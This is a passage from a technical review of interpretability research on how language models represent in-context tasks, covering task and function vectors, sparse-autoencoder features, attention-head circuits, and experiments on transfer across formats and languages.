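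| Token | Execution features | Detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.80 | 0.00 |
| Output (last token of an answer) | 6.46 | 96.76 |
| Input (last token before an arrow) | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Line break | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Opening instruction | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The method partly guarantees this split, because the two groups came from vectors taken at arrows and at outputs. A feature had to be active at arrows to appear in a vector taken there. But features in either group could also have been active everywhere, so the concentration shows that they are not general-purpose. The examples from web text are better evidence, since the autoencoders never trained on prompts with arrows.

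So a task vector taken from the final arrow seems to consist largely of features that prepare the next word, while the model seems to recognise the task earlier, at the demonstrations' answers. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that vectors at those answers supply the one at the final arrow.

The terms "execution feature" and "detection feature" both slightly overstate what these features do. One execution feature signals that an "-ing" form comes next, and another that a city or country does. The model's remaining layers still have to compute the specific word, so these features are closer to triggering the task than executing it. The detection feature for countries responds to phrases such as "Bulgaria's president" in a news report, where there is no input-output pair to detect. It responds to a kind of word, from which other parts of the model could infer the task.

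### Steering with one feature at a time

To test whether single features can induce a task, Kharlapenko and colleagues added each execution feature's direction at the arrow of zero-shot prompts and measured the change in loss on every task. Most features lowered the loss on exactly one task. The main exceptions were features shared by related tasks, especially translation, where a generic "English to foreign language" feature worked for several tasks but had to be combined with a second feature that specified the language.

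The heatmap looks cleaner than the raw results because it rescales each task's effects to run from zero to one, sets everything below 0.2 to zero, and leaves out features with little effect on any task. The unprocessed version still shows that each task vector has only a few features that strongly help its own task, while the rest have weaker and less specific effects. Execution features in Gemma 2 2B were about as specific, although each needed its own steering strength.

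Detection features gave a similar heatmap. The experimenters included one fake demonstration in the prompt and added the feature at its answer. The model then tended to do the matching task on the query, so a signal at an earlier answer can be enough to influence what the model does at the arrow.

Subtracting execution features from prompts with 32 examples had much less specific effects. Many features reduced accuracy on tasks with no obvious connection to them, and features with no clear link to any task also had large effects. Some of this may be general damage, because subtracting a large enough multiple of any direction will disrupt the model. But the model may also need the general-purpose features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) found that features active on a large share of tokens track position and bind parts of the context together,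 among other things. A short list of task-specific features may therefore leave out much of what the model needs.

### The circuit from detection to execution

Steering shows what a feature can do when someone adds it, but not whether the model relies on it in an ordinary few-shot prompt. To investigate this, Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted a method from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The method decomposes the model's activations into features, uses gradients to estimate how much each one affects the right answer, and keeps the most important features and the connections between them as a circuit. Using gradients avoids a separate patching run for every feature.

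The method needed two changes to work on in-context learning. Kharlapenko and colleagues combined each feature's effects over all tokens of the same type, so that one node in the circuit might represent a particular feature at all the arrow tokens. They also measured the loss on every answer in the prompt except the first, because when they scored only the last answer, components that copy from earlier in the prompt tended to obscure the ones that do the task.

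They judged each circuit C by its faithfulness:

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m measures performance, M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every candidate node removed. A score of 1 means the circuit alone performs as well as the whole model. Circuits of 500 nodes averaged 0.6, so much of the performance depends on something outside the circuit. When the experimenters removed nodes only from layers 11 and 12, keeping about 10 to 60 of the nodes in those layers was enough for the same score. Marks and colleagues explained most of a model's performance on subject-verb agreement with fewer than 100 nodes, but their task was simpler and their model much smaller.

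The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18 layers, partly because the gradient estimates were poor in early layers. The circuits therefore start from what the first half of the model has already computed.

The circuits were fairly specific to their tasks. Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested the other tasks. The damage was mostly confined to the target task, except among translation tasks and between similar tasks, such as naming a person's language and naming a place's language.

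The most informative experiment removed the direction of each task's strongest detection feature and then measured how active the execution features were. The attention patterns were held fixed, so the heads still attended to the same tokens and only the information at those tokens changed. Removing a detection feature substantially reduced the activity of the matching execution feature. Translation tasks again affected one another.

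The link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and changing a verb from the present tense to the "-ing" form. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't explain this, but they note that detection for some tasks is split among several narrow features, such as one for journalism, and removing one of these would leave the others in place. That could explain the result on professions, but it is less convincing for "-ing" forms, which have a clear detection feature.

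### Whether the original vector contains these features

Cleaning selects features that make the model answer correctly, and these need not be the features in the original task vector. The cleaned vector often works better than the original, which is a concern because an accurate description of the original should work about equally well. Yang and colleagues' trained vectors also show that optimisation can find effective vectors that extraction does not.

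The starting point offers some protection because, in the decoder formula above, a feature below its threshold contributes nothing, so a small change to its weight doesn't affect the predictions. If the code follows the formula exactly, cleaning can only remove or reweight features that the encoder found in the original vector. But it also couldn't add features that the encoder missed, including all those with negative weights. Mayne and colleagues similarly argue that optimisation avoids the mismatch between the vector and the encoder's training data, but that negative weights remain a more fundamental difficulty.

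The circuit experiments are a better answer because they use ordinary few-shot prompts with no added vector. In these experiments, execution features had large estimated effects and became less active when the experimenters removed the detection features. This is good evidence that the features take part in normal in-context learning, but it doesn't show that they account for most of the task vector's effect. A direct test would be to subtract the cleaned features from the original vector and check whether the remainder still works, but Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report one.

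Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, built a task vector from sparse features without fitting it to the answers. They encoded hidden states from 512 prompts with eight demonstrations and 512 with none, took the difference between the average feature activations, and kept the 256 largest entries. Because they encoded before averaging, the encoder received only normal hidden states, and because they subtracted afterwards, the weights could be negative. Adding the decoded vector improved zero-shot accuracy on film-review sentiment in Llama 3.2 1B. The improvement was largest with their own autoencoder, in which each feature is either on or off. The result suggests that features can rebuild a working task vector without being tuned to do so, but it covers only one task, and 256 features are too many to read as a simple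 description.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoder dictionaries more generally by comparing normal autoencoders with versions in which the feature directions, or the patterns that activate them, were random or stayed close to random. The random and near-random versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). In a simulation where the true features were known, three of four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of them while explaining 71 per cent of the variance. So a readable feature with a causal effect isn't necessarily one of the model's own units. Running task vector cleaning on a partly random dictionary would show how much the cleaning's success depends on the learned features.

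### Removing features in other models

The closest independent test comes from Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They chose features in Gemma 2 2B by how consistently the features were active, rather than by whether they could induce a task. A feature qualified if it was active at the final token in at least 90 per cent of a task's prompts and met a similar requirement across different sets of demonstrations. The researchers then removed all the qualifying features together. The table shows accuracy for one of their three autoencoders, on prompts that the intact model always got right. The controls were same-sized sets of other features with similar activity.

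| Task | Features removed | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with controls removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed an earlier pattern | 5 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Give the label assigned to certain words | 9 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

For every task and autoencoder, removing the chosen features did more damage than removing control features, though in one case the difference was under three points. This supports the claim that small sets of features matter for in-context learning. But several of the features served more than one task, so they may support in-context learning in general. Translation features were also chosen only if they were active for most language pairs, which excludes any that specify only French or German.

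Hoang and colleagues then removed features one at a time and recorded how the scores of every possible next word changed. Removing a feature always subtracts the same direction from the hidden state, but the effect on the output varied widely from prompt to prompt. Only three of 239 features changed the scores in one consistent direction. Most of the rest had diffuse effects or fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for.

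If these features only raised the scores of a fixed set of words, their effects should have been much more consistent. The results fit better with the features acting as triggers, which later layers turn into different outputs for different queries. This evidence is less decisive for task vectors, because the selection would have excluded features that favour the words of one language, and those are the most likely to push the output in a fixed direction.

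*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) also used Gemma 2 2B, and its results support the claim that feature circuits are specific to their tasks. Across six tasks, the model lost a larger share of its original accuracy when a task's own circuit was removed than when another task's was, by 28.3 percentage points on average. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs showed no such difference. But the feature circuits varied a lot between examples of the same task. Features that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only 17.3 per cent of a typical example's circuit.

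In one task, the model had to choose which of two names correctly completed a sentence. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100 per cent, while removing each example's own most important features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features which select the name differ from one example to the next. The prompts had no demonstrations, so this isn't a direct test of task vectors. But if execution in few-shot prompts works in a similar way, averaging over prompts to make a task vector would dilute many of the features used to answer a particular query, and later layers would have to supply them.

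## Testing whether the vector survives a change of format, language or instruction

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) defines abstraction as invariance to changes of language, format or medium that leave a concept's meaning intact. An experimenter can test a task vector for it in four steps:

1. Write prompts for the same relation in several formats.
2. Extract a vector from each format.
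3. Measure how similar these vectors are to each other and to vectors for other relations.
4. Insert each vector into a format it didn't come from, and record which words become more likely.

Step 4 is necessary because vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect on a model's behaviour. Nadaf cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors with the same effect.

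### Comparing vectors from different formats

Opiełka and colleagues ran this test on seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories (such as "apple" to "fruit"), causes and effects, translation, past tenses and plurals. They wrote each relation as open-ended questions in English and in French, and as multiple-choice questions in English, with 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

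They built function vectors from the heads with the highest average indirect effect, computed over all three formats. To find the heads for their concept vectors, they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that gives each head j a score:

S_ab = cos(v_a, v_b)

D_ab = 1 if prompts a and b share a relation, and 0 otherwise

score(j) = ρ(S, D), over all pairs of prompts

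Here v_a is the head's output at the last token of prompt a, cos is cosine similarity, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. The following invented example has four prompts and two heads.

| Pair of prompts | Same relation (D) | Similarity in head A | Similarity in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
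| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Head A scores 0.83, the highest possible score here for a head with six distinct similarities. Head B responds mainly to the format and scores −0.21. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

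In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors grouped by question type. Vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while open-ended and multiple-choice vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal. The concept vectors grouped mainly by relation and more weakly by question type (average similarity 0.55). Some of this contrast follows from the method, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept heads for grouping prompts by relation. Multiple-choice prompts end in a letter instead of a word, but this doesn't explain how the function vectors grouped, because the multiple-choice vectors still formed a separate group when the model had to write out the chosen word.

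The two methods also selected different heads. Their top 20 lists shared no heads in Llama 3.1 70B, one each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and four in Qwen 2.5 7B. Longer lists overlapped more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 lists shared 28 heads, compared with about ten expected if both lists were drawn at random from the model's 1,024 heads.

Opiełka and colleagues take the near-orthogonality as evidence that function vectors contain no format-independent representation of the relation that a linear method could find. This conclusion is too strong. Suppose that each function vector is

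v = 3f + t

where f depends only on the format and t only on the relation. Suppose also that all these components have length one and are at right angles to one another. Two antonym vectors from different formats then have a cosine similarity of 1/10, or 0.1, even though they contain exactly the same t. Vectors for different relations in the same format have a similarity of 9/10, or 0.9. This is close to the observed pattern, so function vectors could contain an abstract component that a larger format component hides. Subtracting each format's average vector before making the comparison would help to show whether they do.

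### Inserting a vector into another format

Opiełka and colleagues used ambiguous prompts to test what the vectors do. Each prompt had three demonstrations of one relation, then two of English-to-French translation, then a query. Models tend to continue with the translation. The researchers added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured whether the model switched to the first relation.

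In one example, the query was "salty" and the first relation was antonyms. Without a vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49 per cent probability to the first part of the French translation and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, after the experimenters added antonym vectors from different formats.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
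|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. The French function vector therefore conveyed the antonym relation but also changed the answer's language. The multiple-choice vector mainly produced the bracket that comes before an answer in multiple-choice prompts.

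Across relations, function vectors from open-ended English prompts usually had the largest effect. Those from French prompts, and especially from multiple-choice prompts, often had much less effect. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the source format. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the answer towards French almost as much as those from French prompts. They seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language, which the model turns into French because the ambiguous prompt contains French.

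With a concept vector, the prompt determines the output language. In a test that used Spanish antonyms and Spanish-to-English translations, a concept vector from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive), rather than the English "dead".

Since concept vectors have almost no effect on zero-shot prompts, they seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains. This may also explain part of their stability, because a model given a vector that only amplifies something in the prompt will answer in that prompt's language and format, whichever prompts the vector was extracted from.

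### Patching between formats

Activation patching might have missed the concept heads because experimenters normally patch between prompts of the same format, which could favour format-specific heads. Opiełka and colleagues therefore patched average head outputs from one format into disrupted prompts in another. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Source format | Target format | Largest average indirect effect | Top five heads that were also top function-vector heads |
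|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | Open-ended French | 0.22 | 4 |
| Open-ended French | Open-ended English | 0.41 | 4 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended English | 0.23 | 3 |
| Multiple-choice | Open-ended French | 0.12 | 4 |
| Open-ended English | Multiple-choice | 0.02 | 2 |
| Open-ended French | Multiple-choice | 0.01 | 1 |

None of the top five concept heads appeared in any of these lists. Patching still selected many of the usual function-vector heads, and it worked surprisingly well from multiple-choice to open-ended prompts, where a single head's output raised the probability of the right English answer by 0.23 on average. That would be hard to explain if the output represented "antonym" only in a form usable in multiple-choice prompts.

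The same kind of source gave an opening bracket in the "salty" example, possibly because that experiment used a much stronger intervention. It added the sum of five heads' outputs, multiplied by ten, whereas patching replaces one head's output at its normal strength. Multiplying the vector also multiplies its format component, which may then dominate the answer.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the relation and function-vector heads execute it, much like the detection and execution features in Gemma 1 2B. They also consider it plausible that concept heads form a backup circuit, because the two sets of heads lie in similar layers and patching shows no effect for concept heads. Neither observation is decisive, since patching can miss heads that work only as a group.

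### Why other tests found robust vectors

Function vectors kept much of their effect when Todd and colleagues moved them between 20 templates. Nadaf obtained even better results in a larger test of 4,032 transfers from one wording to another, covering 12 tasks with eight wordings each in six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, performance fell by less than 10 percentage points for plurals, antonyms and past tenses when vectors were moved to another wording. The largest drop was 17.6 points, for English-to-Spanish translation.

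These results are compatible with near-orthogonality across formats because the changes were milder. Replacing "Q:" with "input:" changes the words around the query, but the model still has to produce the same answer in the same form, so a format component that favours open-ended answers does no harm. In a multiple-choice prompt, the model has to compare the options and usually give a letter.

Nadaf's templates also made the transfer easier, because each contained a word that named the task, as in "The opposite of X is" or "antonym(X) =". A vector could therefore do well just by strengthening a task the prompt already named.

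The extraction method also matters. Nadaf subtracted the average hidden state without demonstrations from the average with them, which should remove much of what the template contributes to both. In the example above, this would shrink the 3f and leave the t, whereas a sum of head outputs keeps both terms. Even among Nadaf's vectors, cosine similarity predicted transfer poorly, explaining at most 1.1 per cent of the variation in accuracy beyond what the task explained.

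Small changes to the answer's form can matter, according to Cheng and Zhang. They replaced the hidden states at all the demonstrations' answers in Llama-3.2-3B. The intervention never transferred between "WORD" and "WORD." for capitalisation, or between "5" and "five" for word length, but it worked 95 to 100 per cent of the time between sentiment labels such as "positive" and "good". The samples were small, and some of the failures may reflect misaligned tokens, because Cheng and Zhang replaced states position by position and a full stop can change the number of tokens in an answer.

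### Instructions instead of examples

A written instruction changes the prompt more, since it can specify the task without any examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, built function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". They had a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with text that didn't describe the task. They tried strings of tokens sampled from the model, Wikipedia passages and instructions for other tasks, all about as probable under the model as the original instruction. The rest of the procedure was the same as for demonstrations, with 20 heads in each vector.

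The experiments covered about 50 tasks and focused on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the instruction vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. So a model doesn't need demonstrations to form a vector that can get it to do the task in another run.

Most of the heads were different, however. The top 20 for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared seven heads in each 3B model and four in each 8B model. Random selection would give fewer than one, so the two mechanisms are related but far from identical. Individual instruction heads also had smaller effects, which suggests that the function is spread across more heads.

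Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors, choosing heads with one kind of prompt (instructions or demonstrations) and taking those heads' average outputs from the other. Mixed vectors always performed worse than ordinary ones. Choosing heads with instructions and taking outputs from demonstrations generally worked better than the reverse. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the heads important for instructions also play a small part when the model learns from demonstrations, whereas the main heads for demonstrations are less useful for instructions.

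Adding both vectors to the same run mostly worked better than adding either one alone, possibly because they contain complementary information. But in some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the benefit comes from intervening more strongly. The comparison of heads is better evidence that the representations differ.

Further training seems to make instruction vectors much more effective. In OLMo 2 7B, the vectors improved after the model was trained on example responses, and again after it was trained on preferences between responses. Vectors from the final version worked almost as well in the base version, which had neither kind of training. The base model could therefore already act on an instruction vector, even though it was less able to produce one. This fits the view that the vector triggers procedures learned before the further training,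 although a vector that abstractly identifies the task could have the same effect.

*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) seems to contradict these results. It reports that models which process text and images form a shared task vector whether the task comes from text, images, examples or an instruction. The test is to transfer a vector from one medium to the other and check whether the model gives the right answer. Successful transfer shows that the vectors have similar effects, but they could still come from different heads or point in different directions. Davidson and colleagues also found that instruction vectors work without instructions, so the main disagreement is over whether to call this a common representation. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a common representation may exist outside function vectors.

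### Heads whose output names the task

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a candidate for this common representation. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and looked for words that describe the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, one head in layer 16 gave "cities" for both "The capital city of Japan is" and a list of countries and capitals. The same head gave "companies" when the task was to name a product's maker.

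They call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies for a given task and style of prompt if, in at least 10 per cent of prompts, at least one of its top ten words is on a list of terms for the task. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73 per cent of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. Davidson and colleagues found much less overlap for function-vector heads. The lexical task heads were mostly different from the top 20 function-vector heads in the same model.

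The two overlap figures are not directly comparable, because the lexical criterion is lenient and can include heads whose outputs rarely name the task. The causal test is more convincing. Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts for a task, scaled them up and patched them into zero-shot prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering 10 to 90 per cent of performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though that task used some of the same heads.

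These results are the best evidence so far for an abstract task identity that affects behaviour. The lexical heads represent the task similarly in both styles of prompt, people can read their output as words, and the output can trigger the task without examples. Strengthening this output also increased the number of later fact-retrieval heads that produced the right answer. This suggests that the lexical heads specify what to retrieve and other heads retrieve it.

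But the words are often less specific than the task. "Cities" describes the answer to a question about capitals, but it would fit a question about a country's largest city just as well. "Opposite" comes closer to naming a relation. The wide range of effects also suggests that lexical heads are only part of how models represent tasks, as Yang, Li and colleagues acknowledge. They studied tasks with simple verbal descriptions, and their method would miss a representation that doesn't correspond to any word.

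Concept vectors and lexical task heads both carry information across formats, but only the lexical heads clearly work in zero-shot prompts. This may be partly because the researchers selected heads differently. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that distinguish all seven relations at once, and they note that this could miss heads specific to one relation. Yang, Li and colleagues selected heads separately for each task, so a head for "opposite" could qualify without distinguishing past tenses from plurals. Running the zero-shot test on concept heads selected for a single relation would show how much the selection method matters.

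The lexical heads may also explain why rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy. They tended to be more active in prompts that the model answered correctly, and amplifying them corrected some failures. Ambiguous examples could activate the wrong heads. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model answered "Bluesmobile" with "America" instead of the carmaker Dodge, because the second pair could match a product with either its maker or its country. Such prompts weakened the heads for makers and strengthened those for countries. So a change of wording may sometimes change the strength of a shared representation without replacing it.

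### Vectors that carry over to other languages

Translation is an unusual case because the target language is part of the task. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish prompts in three models with 2 to 3 billion weights (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya). They added each vector to zero-shot prompts for 120 English words and measured how far the correct translations into ten languages moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

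The correct translations moved up in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and the effect was strongest in the middle layers. The tokens with the largest gains often included translations into several languages. For "password", the vector made Gemma 2 2B favour words in Italian, French, Spanish and Russian. The different translation directions also shared six to eight of their top ten heads, depending on the model.

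Laiyk and colleagues point out that a correct translation can rise from 10,000th to 5,000th place in the model's ranking and still have almost no chance of being its answer. They also removed the vector's direction from the residual stream, which lowered the rank of correct translations both in the language the vector came from and in others. General benchmark scores changed by only one or two points, so the direction seems to matter for translation in particular.

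This apparent abstraction comes from losing information the task requires. A full representation of "English to French" must specify French. A vector that promotes words in many languages represents only the broader task of translating out of English, so the prompt or another component must supply the target language. Kharlapenko and colleagues' generic "English to foreign language" feature had the same limitation. For antonyms, by contrast, an abstract vector should leave out the language. Invariance to a change therefore counts in a vector's favour only if the change leaves the task the same.

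*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tests transfer on a task where the language isn't part of the rule. Function vectors improved emotion detection in other languages when the prompt also had demonstrations. When the prompt had none, the vectors reproduced only part of the demonstrations' effect. This suggests that the vectors carry something useful across languages, while the demonstrations supply further information about the task or its answers.

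### Whether models rely on the abstract heads

If concept heads are only an unused backup, removing them should do little damage. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. Each prompt gave three solved examples and then an abstract pattern to complete, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which should continue with "risk".

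They ranked the heads in three ways. The function-vector ranking used an estimate of each head's average indirect effect. The concept ranking used representational similarity analysis over English words, German words and symbols, in open-ended and multiple-choice formats. The third ranking was based on how closely each head's pattern of similarities matched that of electrical brain activity in people doing a version of the task. They then set the outputs of more and more of the top heads to zero, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing equal numbers of random heads.

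| Ranking | Largest extra loss of accuracy, in points | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Concept heads | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Heads similar to brain activity | 12.8 | 24.5% |

Over the first 30 per cent of heads removed, removing function-vector or concept heads did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models. Similarity to the brain was a weaker guide to which heads mattered, and its average correlation with the estimated indirect effect was only 0.017.

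The damage from removing concept heads suggests that they aren't idle, but it doesn't contradict the earlier patching results. The model could need concept heads to use the examples even if those heads can't start the task on their own. That would fit their small effect in zero-shot prompts.

The result is still weak evidence about the concept heads in particular. Removing 19.5 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's heads takes out about 1,000, whereas the concept vectors used at most a few. Opiełka and colleagues had found that longer lists of concept heads contain more function-vector heads than expected by chance, and removing those could cause some of the damage. The random heads also came from a different mixture of layers.

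Pinier and colleagues ran a smaller test that distinguishes between encoding a pattern and using it to answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, they removed 130 heads that attend strongly to repeated items. Accuracy fell from 70.5 to 65.0 per cent, but a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of later concept heads.

A better test of the two explanations that Opiełka and colleagues proposed would be to remove only the concept heads that have no measurable indirect effect and leave all the function-vector heads intact. A large loss would support the idea that concept heads detect the relation for other heads to use. If the loss appeared only after the experimenters also disabled the function-vector heads, it would support the backup explanation.

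## Separating recognition of the task from learning its rule

A model that reads a few film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" can often classify the next one without using which label goes with which review. The reviews and the two words are enough to suggest sentiment classification, which the model learned in training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition. In task learning, the model learns the rule from the pairs themselves. A task vector can hold much less in task recognition, because it only has to point to something the model already knows.

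Under pure recognition, the pairing makes no difference to the prediction:

P(y | x, {(x_i, y_i)}) = P(y | x, {x_i}, {y_i})

Here x is the query, y is a possible answer and each (x_i, y_i) is a demonstration. The right-hand side depends on all the inputs and labels but not on how they are paired.

Pan and colleagues separated the two abilities by changing the labels. The following invented example has two demonstrations and the query "I loved every minute".

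| Setting | Label after "A delightful film" | Label after "Dull and far too long" | Answer counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | positive | negative | positive |
| Random | negative | negative | positive |
| Abstract | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the labels are random, the pairs don't show the rule, so a model can only do well by recognising the task and relying on what it already knows. With abstract labels, neither the labels nor the prompt's wording identifies the task, so the model has to learn from the pairs what 0 and 1 stand for. The experimenters reassigned the numbers in every prompt because models tend to associate "0" with "negative".

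The experiments covered GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets. Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 percentage points with eight randomly labeled demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, while large models improved steeply as demonstrations were added. With 16 demonstrations, OPT-66B and the largest GPT-3 did as well with numbers as labels as with the real labels.

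The two settings don't isolate the abilities perfectly. Random labels mislead a model that learns from pairs, so the flat curve could hide an improvement in recognition among the larger models. Abstract labels test something fairly modest, since a model that already distinguishes praise from criticism only needs to learn new names for them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that apparent task learning may be an advanced form of task recognition, in which the model maps the demonstrations back to concepts from its training.

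### Small models learn too

Later evidence contradicts the claim that small models can't learn a new mapping. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two classes, such as sentences about animals and sentences about food. They measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. With invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", the smallest model had an average margin of 0.32, which makes the right label about 1.4 times as likely as the wrong one. The 8B model had a margin of 2.43, which makes the right label about 11 times as likely.

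They also used real words as labels, once in the normal way and once exchanged, so that "food" marked the sentences about animals. This separates the two influences within one kind of prompt:

R = (m_normal + m_exchanged) / 2

P = (m_normal − m_exchanged) / 2

Each m is a margin, and the demonstrations determine which label is correct. R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations, and P is the part that follows the meaning of the words.

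| Qwen3 model | Follows the demonstrations (R) | Follows word meaning (P) | Margin with exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

The smallest model responds to the demonstrations, but the meaning of the label words cancels the demonstrations' effect. A test that recorded only the model's final answers with flipped labels would wrongly suggest that it had learned nothing. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that models with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights learned from flipped labels, even though they replace some or all attention with other mechanisms.

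Recognition and learning may compete during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tested several models at successive stages of training. Accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels often moved in opposite directions, in some models more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of competition than it sounds, since two unrelated scores that kept changing would do the same about half the time.

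### Scoring attention heads against the answer words

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for each ability. Their method, task subspace logit attribution, uses the output matrix, which has a vector for every token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the final hidden state. The vectors for a task's answer words span the task subspace. In sentiment classification, this is the plane spanned by the vectors for "positive" and "negative" within the model's much larger space.

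Let U be the matrix whose columns are the answer words' vectors, and let a be a head's output at the final token. The method scores each head as follows:

P_U = U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ

recognition score = ‖P_U · a‖

learning score = [mean over wrong answers y′ of a · (u_right − u_y′)] / ‖P_U · a‖

P_U projects a vector onto the subspace, and each u is the vector for one answer word. The recognition score measures how much of the head's output lies in the subspace. The learning score measures how well that part of the output distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones.

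In a toy example, the model has three dimensions, the vector for "positive" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "negative" is (0, 1, 0), and the right answer is "positive".

| Head output | Recognition score | Learning score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5, 2) | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| (−3, −3, 1) | 4.24 | 0 |

The first head raises both answer words equally, and adding its output tilts the hidden state towards the plane. The second mostly turns the hidden state within the plane, towards "positive". The third gets the same recognition score as the first even though it makes both answers less likely, because the length of a projection doesn't depend on its sign. The learning score is also flawed because it doesn't account for the size of the head's contribution, so a head with almost no effect can rank highly.

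The researchers summed each head's scores over 50 prompts per dataset and selected the top 3 per cent for each kind, or about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B. The recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels, and the learning heads more to the query. Because the method doesn't use attention patterns to select heads, this difference is independent evidence that the two groups have different functions.

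Recognition heads were also much more consistent across datasets. In three Llama models, removing the heads found with film reviews reduced accuracy to almost zero on two tasks with answers such as "true" and "false". The effect was smaller in the Qwen models.

### Removing the heads and adding their outputs

Accuracy alone can't show which ability an ablation has damaged, so Yang, Cho and Inoue also measured how often the model predicted one of the permitted answers, correct or not. In Llama 3 8B, averaged over seven datasets, this share was nearly 100 per cent with all heads intact. Removing the top recognition heads cut it to about 20 per cent, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the top learning heads reduced the share by about 10 per cent but lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent, so the model was choosing among the permitted answers more or less at random.

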